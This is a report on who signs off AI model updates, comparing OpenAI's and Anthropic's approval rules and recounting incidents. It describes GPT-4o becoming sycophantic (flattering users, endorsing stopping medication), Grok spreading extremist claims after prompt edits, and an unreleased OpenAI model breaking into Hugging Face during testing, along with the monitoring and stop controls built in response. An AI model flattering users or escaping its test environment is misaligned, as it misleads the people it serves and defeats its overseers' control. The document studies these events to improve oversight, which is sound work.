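# Single-signatory approval of AI model updates: how it works, what accountability it gives, and how it compares with joint approval

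## The decision to release a model update and the people in it

Under single-signatory approval, one designated person, the sole signatory, must approve a change to an AI model before it is released, and that person's approval is enough to release it. Under the main alternative, joint approval (also called multi-party sign-off), two or more parties must each approve.

For the purposes of approval, a model update is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour, whether or not it involves training. Companies often have to decide whether to release one, because they retrain a chatbot's model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools while keeping its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o within a year of launching it in May 2024, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update that went wrong.

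### Kinds of update, and which of them a company can undo

The most visible kind of update is a new model. The developer trains new weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer, and deploys them. Astra is a recent example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that it therefore needed stronger safeguards. If a new model disappoints, a company that has kept the old one can go back to it.

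More often the developer trains an existing model further, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4o in April 2025. It started the rollout on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, as a quick partial fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

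So the company could undo the update fairly quickly, but not all of its effects. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One of them wrote on Reddit that the chatbot had backed a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

A new system prompt can cause trouble without any retraining. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*, the company traced the fault to Grok's prompt and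 conceded that someone had bypassed the existing review process for prompt changes. Two months later xAI itself instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and users complained of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). Prompt changes are very easy to undo, because a prompt is a piece of text and the company can restore the old one.

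A company can tighten or loosen a model's safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and access checks around it, without changing its weights. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the new monitoring samples every token (roughly, every word fragment) that the model handles, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and requires about 20% more computing. That extra computing gives a company a standing reason to propose loosening the safeguards in a later update.

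New tools and features are another kind of update. In July 2026 Meta let users of its image model use public Instagram accounts as a visual reference, then withdrew the feature less than a week later, after users objected, according to Gulf News' *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*. Widening access is also an update, such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train their own variants of it). The developer can later withdraw that access, but it cannot undo what customers have already done with it.

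Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages, with a safety review before a model advances to the next: research in sealed environments, practical work by OpenAI's staff, and release to outsiders. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that in the second stage staff can let a model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack, code and internal infrastructure, and that the dangers include leaks of data to places nobody authorised. For research workloads, OpenAI has built a control that halts further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, but it has no way to recall data that a model has already sent.

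The last kind of release is the release of weights, where the developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download and run. Whoever approves it cannot later reverse the decision, because everyone who has the file keeps it. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT‑4o affair that OpenAI could not have rolled the model back if it had been open.

### Five roles

Taking a model update from idea to users involves five jobs. In a small company, one person may do several of them.

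OpenAI's engineers first build a ChatGPT update by training a base model on good answers written by people or by other models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments separately before merging them, so an engineer who vouches for one adjustment is not vouching for the combined model. In April 2025, each change in an update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, partly because a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

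Testers find out what the mixture does. In its 2025 account, OpenAI described using automated test sets, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and trials in which a small number of users get the new version. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside evaluators that OpenAI gave access to internal models and systems in November 2026.

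An adviser, which can be one person or a committee, reads the evidence package and recommends what to do. The package contains the testers' results, an analysis of the risks and a description of the safeguards. The adviser cannot order or block a release. At OpenAI, the adviser is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders.

Test scores seldom settle whether to release an update, so someone has to decide. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT‑6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, with a version that gives shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's review of the accompanying safety report, average answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. The score on that test, adjusted for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on its harder variant from 27.2 to 22.8. Factual errors rose on all six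 of OpenAI's measures, though they stayed below those of the August model. Somebody had to judge that the improvement in tone and brevity outweighed the loss in accuracy, and so accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

The fifth job is reversing the decision afterwards, which typically falls to a board of directors. The board's power depends on how reversible the update is. It can order the company to restore last month's model, but it can do very little once a model's weights have been published.

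People use the word "approval" for what any of the last three do. A committee "approves" a launch when it recommends it, an executive when she orders it, and a board when it reviews the decision and lets it stand. The three differ in what happens when they say no. The update can still be released if an adviser says no, but not if the decider does. A board that can only reverse the decision acts after users already have the update.

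Before OpenAI launched its GPT‑4o update, some of its expert testers, who had no power to stop the launch, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it in its launch process. The automated results looked good, the trial users liked the model, and OpenAI launched the update. It later said this was the wrong call.

### One signature, two, or two of three

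Suppose a company retrains its chat model once a month, and someone must approve each new version. The safety officer, the head of product or the head of security could plausibly do it.

At first the company makes the safety officer the sole signatory, so a model update needs her approval and no one else's. Later the company requires the head of product to sign as well, which is joint approval. It then adds the head of security and accepts any two of the three signatures. A rule's quorum is the number of approvals it requires out of the number of people who may give them, so the company has moved from a quorum of one of one to two of two, and then to two of three.

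Reviewers can make two kinds of error. One is a missed fault, the approval of a harmful update. A reviewer would make this error by approving the March version if it had started agreeing with users who want to stop their medication. The other is a wrongful block, the rejection or delay of a sound update, for example because of a strange test result that turns out to mean nothing.

All three rules give the same result when everyone agrees. They part company when the reviewers disagree:

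| Safety officer | Head of product | Head of security | Safety officer alone | Safety officer and head of product | Any two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Release | Release | Release |
| Yes | No | Yes | Release | No release | Release |
| Yes | No | No | Release | No release | No release |
| No | Yes | Yes | No release | No release | Release |

As long as neither person reads less carefully because the other is reading too, requiring a second signature can only block releases that the safety officer would have approved alone. This can stop faulty versions she missed, but it can also block sound ones. A rule requiring any two of three signatures is harder to compare with a sole signatory. In the last row, it releases a version that the safety officer would have stopped, which could either correct her mistake or let through a fault she caught, so a rule with more signatories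 is not always stricter. How much any of these rules helps depends on how often each reviewer errs and how often they make the same mistake.

The rules also distribute vetoes differently. A veto is the power to block a release without the power to order one. Each signatory has a veto under a two-of-two rule, but no single person has one under a two-of-three rule. A sole signatory can both block and order a release. If the company let its board stop a launch beforehand, the board would have a veto and the safety officer would, strictly speaking, no longer be a sole signatory, because her approval would not be enough. She would still be one if the board could only reverse a launch afterwards.

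Absences can also delay approval. If the safety officer falls ill in the week of the April version, approval stalls under the first rule unless she has a deputy. Under the second rule, it stalls if either signatory is away. The two-of-three rule still works with one person absent.

A missed fault is also easier to discover than a wrongful block. Users noticed GPT‑4o's flattery within days, but when a good update is blocked, they keep the old model and see no sign that anything happened. In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, saying that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the delay was necessary. A company that judges its signatory by visible mistakes will therefore mostly count the faults that person missed.

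### Why a company might choose one signatory

The sole signatory is an idealized case that helps in thinking about real policies, which combine it with advice and later review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, comes close to this case. The chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision, the Safety Advisory Group only recommends, and the board may reverse the result. The framework also calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported.) Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer decide together, and in one special case the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve.

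A single signature is attractive partly because it is fast. Each additional approver has to find time to review the evidence, and updates come quickly. OpenAI replaced the 7 October version of GPT‑6 Luna after 22 days. In the invented company, a two-week review takes up half of the monthly cycle. Speed also matters for safety when the update fixes a problem, as when OpenAI changed a prompt late on a Sunday night. OpenAI's framework explicitly lets the company's leadership decide without the advisory group, so that the group cannot "filibuster".

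The other attraction of a sole signatory is that one person clearly owns the decision. In its account of the GPT‑4o launch, OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch the model", without naming anyone. A reader learns that the company made a mistake, but not who weighed the testers' unease against the good scores or what that person had read. With a sole signatory, the company at least knows whom to ask. This may not amount to accountability, however. The signatory may have seen only a thin summary or had no real freedom to refuse, and signing a form does not by itself expose them to any consequence.

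The case for the policy therefore depends on what the signatory must answer for and to whom. It also depends on which harmful updates one reader would miss but a second reader, or a different procedure, would stop.

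## Who makes the final decision under the laboratories' published policies

OpenAI's published rules come close to single-signatory approval and Anthropic's to joint approval, though each company leaves some questions open. (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are outside this comparison, so it does not show what is usual in the industry.)

### OpenAI's chief executive

OpenAI often refers to the decision-maker as its "leadership", including in an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025) and in its announcement of the current version of its Preparedness Framework. Appendix B of the framework defines leadership as "the CEO or a person designated by them", so the word means one person, though readers could take it to mean a committee of executives. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy a model and whether to accept the residual risk.

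The framework does not limit whom the chief executive may designate. He could choose the head of safety, or the head of the division that built the model, for one release or for a whole year. OpenAI does not promise to publish the name, so outsiders may not know whom to ask about a release. But the power to designate means someone can still sign when the chief executive is ill.

Before the final decision, staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the decision-maker. The group can ask for deeper study, such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It then judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping novices create known biological weapons. A model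 at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm.

If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report explaining how the harm could occur, which safeguards address each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a different kind of release. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The listed options do not include recommending that the model never be released, although demanding safeguards that do not yet exist would have the same effect.

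Suppose a new model can help a novice make a known chemical weapon. Its filters block most such requests, but testers get some through. The advisory group concludes that the filters are not good enough and asks for another month of work. The chief executive thinks the remaining risk is small and wants to launch on Monday. Can he launch without the group's agreement?

OpenAI's policy can be read as barring the chief executive from overruling the advisory group when it finds a High model's safeguards inadequate. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it makes the group responsible for assessing whether they do. On this reading, the chief executive can choose only among releases that the group has cleared.

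This seems to conflict with the rest of the framework, which lets leadership approve or reject the group's recommendations, or decide without the group taking part. If the chief executive can leave the group out of a decision, the group can hardly have a veto over it. He therefore probably makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are good enough, and can launch on Monday.

The group decides a few matters itself. It approves the company's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and it rules on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. If the head of product argued that an update was too minor for review, the group could overrule her, but it could then only examine the update and give advice.

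### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's chief executive, or his designee, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, which OpenAI says is meant to provide both continuity and fresh perspectives. But a member who advises against a launch may need the person she advised to reappoint her a month later. The rule therefore does little to protect the group's independence, which depends heavily on the people involved. Executives commonly pick their own advisers, and the arrangement doesn't prove that members hold back.

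When the group needs a final decision, the chair makes it. A divided group therefore does not have to vote, and the chair could recommend a release that most members oppose. OpenAI says it will document the group's decision and reasoning, but it does not specifically promise to record who disagreed. The person who appointed the chair may therefore receive the chair's own opinion as the group's advice.

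The chair has a larger role in urgent cases. If OpenAI learns that a risk of severe harm is developing rapidly, it can ask the group to fast-track a report while the chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

Still, staff and the board's safety committee could find out if the chief executive overruled the group. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information, and the committee can require reports from him.

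For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and its reasons for deploying the model. It does not promise to publish what its Safety Advisory Group recommended, so people outside the company may not be able to tell whether the chief executive followed the group's advice.

He is also responsible for funding the work that the framework requires, so one person decides how much safeguard work to pay for and later whether the result is good enough. This can be useful, since he can spend money on reducing a risk if he is uneasy about it. It can also tempt him to accept a weak safeguard because a better one would come out of the same budget.

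### What OpenAI's board can stop

OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. That September, Peters reported in The Verge that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, it would have the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

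Appendix B, dated April 2025, lists different powers. The committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require information from leadership. The full board may, where necessary, reverse a decision or order another course of action. The appendix does not mention delaying a release.

The difference matters because OpenAI's chief executive is strictly a sole signatory only if the board cannot stop a launch beforehand. The board's power to reverse a decision may well apply both before and after a launch, because the chief executive decides before the model is released and the board could step in between. In 2024 OpenAI also announced a power to delay launches, and the appendix does not withdraw it.

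The board can use any such power before a launch only if it learns of the launch in time. Under Appendix B, the chief executive does not have to tell the committee beforehand or wait for its answer. If he decides on Friday and the model goes out on Monday, directors who hear about it on Tuesday can only order a rollback. The briefings that OpenAI promised in 2024 would help if they came early enough. Even then, the launch would go ahead unless the directors intervened, whereas under joint approval it could not go ahead until a second person signed.

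OpenAI, for example, concluded on 7 August 2026 that GPT‑6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in its account of the path to release, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced.

Appendix B did not require the committee or the board to vote on that release. The rules do not show what the directors did. They may have pressed for stronger safeguards or only listened to a briefing.

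Six days after the release, Christiano (2026) announced that he was joining the board. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* described the committee's role as overseeing risk management at the company. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also argued that the world should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, outsiders have little reason to trust the board's power to reverse a release until they can see how the board uses it.

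### The rewriting of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI announced the revision of its framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which mostly describes better ways to contain and monitor models during training and testing. None of the changes it describes affects who approves a release.

One of the policies, OpenAI's, spreads the power to stop work across several teams. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company can give more people the power to pause a training run than the power to release a model, because a mistaken release may be impossible to undo, while a mistaken pause wastes time and computing.

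The new framework does not seem to have appeared by mid-November 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. In November, OpenAI wrote that it "may" review its determinations with the advisory group, under the oversight of the board's committee. This is weaker than Appendix B, which makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. But the November statement also covers earlier stages such as research and internal use, so the weaker word may not mean OpenAI has changed how it approves releases.

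In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. If so, OpenAI decided on its first Critical release under rules it had expected to revise first.

OpenAI's other relevant document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European AI rules. It does not replace the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach when it announced the new document.

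The newer document does not say who approves releases. It says only that a model "may be approved" for further development and internal use, and may be deployed, if its residual risk is acceptable. It makes two companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but OpenAI does not say that the board can block a release. For more on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B, which leaves them to the chief executive.

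### Anthropic's two officers

Anthropic's chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.4 of that policy, in force since 8 July 2026, both approve a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's models and explains whether their benefits justify the risks.

Internal specialists draft the report, and the company asks other staff to look for weaknesses in it. The company usually also seeks comments from trusted outsiders. The two officers receive the report and this feedback, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

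The policy sends internal critics' feedback to the directors with the report, but it does not set up a standing committee like OpenAI's advisory group. If an engineer objects that a test was too easy and both officers dismiss the objection, the board and the trust should still receive it. OpenAI's directors can demand such material, but they would have to know to ask for it.

Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two officers. It is most naturally read as requiring both to approve, so either can veto a release. In the chemical weapon example, if the chief executive wanted to launch on Monday and the Responsible Scaling Officer refused, the model would stay unreleased. But the wording could also fit a practice in which the two discuss the matter and the chief executive's view prevails. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for judgement calls about interpreting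 the policy, and so might claim the right to settle the question. Presumably the board would step in if the dispute became serious.

A veto over a Risk Report also has limited force. The report covers models that the public is already using, as well as some internal ones, and the policy does not say that the company must withdraw those models if an officer refuses to approve the report.

The policy also does not say who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer, for how long, or who may dismiss them. Anthropic promises to maintain the position and calls its holder "a designated member of staff". If the chief executive makes these decisions, the second signatory's job depends on the first. The officer could still catch an honest mistake, but would offer less protection against a chief executive who was determined to launch.

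Anthropic provides some protection against a lax officer. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. There is no comparable safeguard specific to the position for a strict officer under pressure to sign, though the general protection against retaliation for staff who report breaches might help. The policy also provides no deputy for either officer so, taken literally, it could leave a report waiting while one of them is away.

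### Releases between Anthropic's reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not for each new model. A model may therefore come out weeks after the two officers approved the last report, and their approval of that report does not establish who approves the new model.

Anthropic's policy only partly specifies who makes the final decision. It lists "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", based on the company's risk assessments, among the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties. That clause does not mention the chief executive, so the one approval that the policy expressly calls for may be the officer's alone. If that approval is also enough, Anthropic has joint approval of its Risk Reports but single-signatory approval of at least some individual releases.

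The two officers may, however, have approved the release in advance. Their determination on a Risk Report also covers the deployment plans that follow from it, which could include a model due six weeks later. The decision would then still be joint, but the officers would have approved the model before seeing its final test results. In practice the chief executive surely knows about major launches and may well approve each of them, but the policy leaves unclear whether he has to.

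Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not specify who signs that analysis. For certain powerful models deployed only internally, Anthropic commits to explaining in its next Risk Report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable, though its staff may have been using the model for months by then.

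### When a company points to its rivals

Anthropic requires more approvals when its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. For example, a model might give useful help to 400 people who want to carry out cyberattacks. If 390 of them can already get equally good help from a rival's model, the new model would help only ten more people. The company might then argue that the release is acceptable, even though 400 would be too many if its model were the only one available.

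This argument can be correct, but once several companies have released such models, each can point to the others and say that its own model adds little risk, while the total risk stays high. The people making the argument also often want to launch, which is a good reason to have someone else check it.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the Risk Report needs explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the two officers, making four approvals in all. Normally the officers decide and then notify the board and the Trust, so the decision stands even if neither responds. When their approval is required, the report remains unapproved until both give it.

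The phrase "a major role" is the rule's weak point because Anthropic does not specify who judges whether it applies. If the two officers do, they decide when a rule that limits their own power takes effect, and they could avoid the rule by presenting the comparison with rivals as a minor supporting point. The directors and trustees would have some chance of noticing, because the report must explain how the comparison affected the company's judgement. It must also compare the company's models and safeguards with those of competitors. Both requirements apply when the industry's overall risk is high and the company relies even partly on marginal risk.

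OpenAI may also adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if a rival developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The chief executive still makes the final decision.

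Anthropic requires additional approvers for an adjustment, while OpenAI requires certain conditions and public disclosure. OpenAI's approach has the advantage that outsiders can criticise the adjustment. But the person who wants to make it also has the last word on whether the company has met the conditions, whereas Anthropic's board and trust can refuse an adjustment.

Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the company's choice of reviewers requires the trust's approval. The policy gives neither the trust nor the board an express power to reverse an ordinary decision by the two officers. A company's board can normally overrule its executives anyway, but Anthropic has not written down when or how its board would do so here.

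### Who can change the rules

At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard decision-making process. The chief executive makes the decision at the end of that process, so he could approve a new version that reduced the group's role, unless the board reversed him. This makes the group's review a weaker limit on him than it would be if he could not change it.

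At Anthropic, the two officers propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and the board approves them in consultation with the trust, so the officers cannot remove a constraint on their own. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. The company revised the policy four times between the beginning of April and early July 2026.

The table sets out who does what under each company's rules. Anthropic has three rows because its policy treats the three situations differently.

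| Decision | Adviser | Who appoints the adviser | Decider | Who can reverse the decision | What the company publishes | Type of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release covered by the Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Board | For major deployments: testing, results and reasons; safeguards too if the model is beyond the High threshold | Sole, unless the board can step in before launch |
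| Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | Internal specialists and reviewers, usually also outsiders | No rule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No express rule | Risk Report, with a notice of each redaction | Joint |
| Anthropic: Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | As above | No rule | Both officers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No express rule | As above, with a comparison with competitors | Joint |
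| Anthropic: individual release between reports | No rule | No rule | Responsible Scaling Officer; chief executive's part not specified | No express rule | Risk analysis, if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Unclear |

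## Which updates need a signature

A signatory can stop only the updates that reach her. Suppose an engineer at the invented company rewrites three lines of the chatbot's system prompt. If he regards the edit as a model update, it waits for the safety officer's signature, but if he regards it as routine maintenance, it goes live within minutes and she never hears of it. The engineer therefore decides whether she reviews the edit, and requiring a second or third signature would not change that.

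The company can't send the signatory every update. If staff make 200 changes a month and she spends half an hour on each, she needs 100 hours. So the company sets a threshold, and someone has to decide which changes meet it. That person can waste her time with a trivial change or let a serious one launch without her signature. People who want to launch their own work have a reason to lean towards the second mistake.

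### What the laboratories' rules cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach the High or Critical threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already covers the resulting risks. OpenAI's examples include all frontier models meant for outside release and any agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that goes well beyond what earlier systems could do, even if only staff will use it. The framework also applies to a significant change in how the company offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply.

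Incremental updates fall under the framework only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes from one it has already found to be below the High threshold, whether by fine-tuning, distillation (training a new model to imitate the older one) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model needs less computing power). These new versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly.

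This is sensible for quantized models, since a compressed copy of a model that cannot help build a weapon probably can't either. Fine-tuning is riskier because it can teach a model new skills. The rule is also circular. OpenAI requires automated capability tests for every covered model, but a small update becomes covered only when someone has noticed or suspects a jump in capability, so someone must either test the update before the framework requires it or guess. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, but engineers won't consult the group about an update if they have no doubts about it.

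The framework also covers only very large harms, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An update that makes a chatbot flatter its users, as one to GPT‑4o did in April 2025, would rarely cause harm on that scale. OpenAI handles lesser harms, and the risks of AI persuasion, outside the framework. The rule that gives the chief executive the final decision therefore does not clearly apply to the updates that users are most likely to notice.

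OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and its risk categories include harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. It requires a Model Report, which documents the company's assessment of a model's risks and safeguards. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting those risks. Further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model, or a serious incident could do this.

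For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs updating. It makes an exception if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception avoids writing a report on a model OpenAI is about to replace, but OpenAI does not say what happens to the old report if the newer model is delayed.

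OpenAI may run "light touch evaluations" between full assessments, for example when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. The company says it may do this "from time to time", so it has not promised to test every update. Under this framework, a worrying result does not lead directly to a new signature.

Anthropic's trigger for a separate risk analysis is a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed in public, so a model with weaker filters but no greater capability would not meet it. Anthropic does promise to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report, or to track noteworthy departures and report them, generally in the next one. The public might therefore learn that staff had loosened a filter only months after the change. Anthropic also says it should make a strong attempt to prevent lasting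 changes from significantly increasing the risk.

The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so the same person may decide both whether a model is significantly more capable and whether to approve its deployment. This helps keep the classification consistent, but the officer could miss a classification mistake when deciding on approval.

The table applies these rules to five invented updates. Some answers are matters of interpretation.

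| Update | OpenAI: does the Preparedness Framework cover it? | OpenAI: does the Model Report need updating? | Anthropic: does it need a separate public risk analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much more capable new model for the public | Yes | It needs its own report | Yes |
| A cheaper, compressed copy of a model below the High threshold | Ordinarily no | Probably not | No |
| A new system prompt that gives the chatbot a political slant | Probably not | Only if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | No |
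| Looser filters on a model that can help make weapons | Yes, if the old Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies | Yes, if they materially undermine that case | No, but Anthropic must track and report a noteworthy change |
| Permission for customers to fine-tune an existing model | Yes, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Yes, if it materially undermines that case | Not for that reason alone |

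### The changes to Grok's instructions

The third row of the table resembles what happened at xAI. In February 2025, users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin said the employee, who had come from OpenAI, had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had played no part.

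xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should". He had a point, since xAI left its prompts open to view and outsiders caught the problem. But they caught it after release. Babuschkin did not say whether any rule had required the employee to ask first, so the employee may have ignored a rule or may simply have thought the edit too small to need approval.

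The May change happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th, when someone altered the prompt of the bot that answers users on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This time xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, but it said someone had bypassed it. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted 'white genocide' mentions* reported that the company blamed a "rogue employee" but did not identify the person. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI also did not explain how the change got through. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the employee exploited a weakness in the process or had the authority to skip it.

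xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every edit. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed. Only the added checks could stop a bad edit before users saw its effects.

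In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had told it in its public instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). xAI instead blamed an update to other code, late on 7 July, which it said had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions (*Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, Engadget, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot.

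If xAI's explanation is right, a reviewer could have approved that update without realising that it altered the prompt, and a check on edits to the prompt file would have missed the change. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that the published prompt history also lacked one of the passages xAI blamed. He called the company's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate and suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

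A company could automate approval in the same way. Before each release, its software would assemble the full instructions the model would receive, compare them with the last approved version and block the release if they differ. The check would apply whether an engineer called the change a prompt edit, a code fix or maintenance, but it would not work if the same engineer could switch it off.

The February and May changes are poor evidence for or against having a single signatory. According to xAI, nobody confirmed the first before it went live, and whoever made the second evaded review. Either could have happened at a company that required three signatures.

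### GPT‑4 Turbo and the joint safety board

Executives can also disagree about whether a model needs review. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, and executives disputed whether it had to review GPT‑4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable version of GPT‑4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

Mira Murati testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that, while she was the company's chief technology officer, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The article mentions only "a new AI model", which other accounts identify as GPT‑4 Turbo.

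Murati's testimony carries some weight because she faced a penalty for lying, but she now runs a competing company. She also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). That makes it a little less likely that she was simply seeking revenge.

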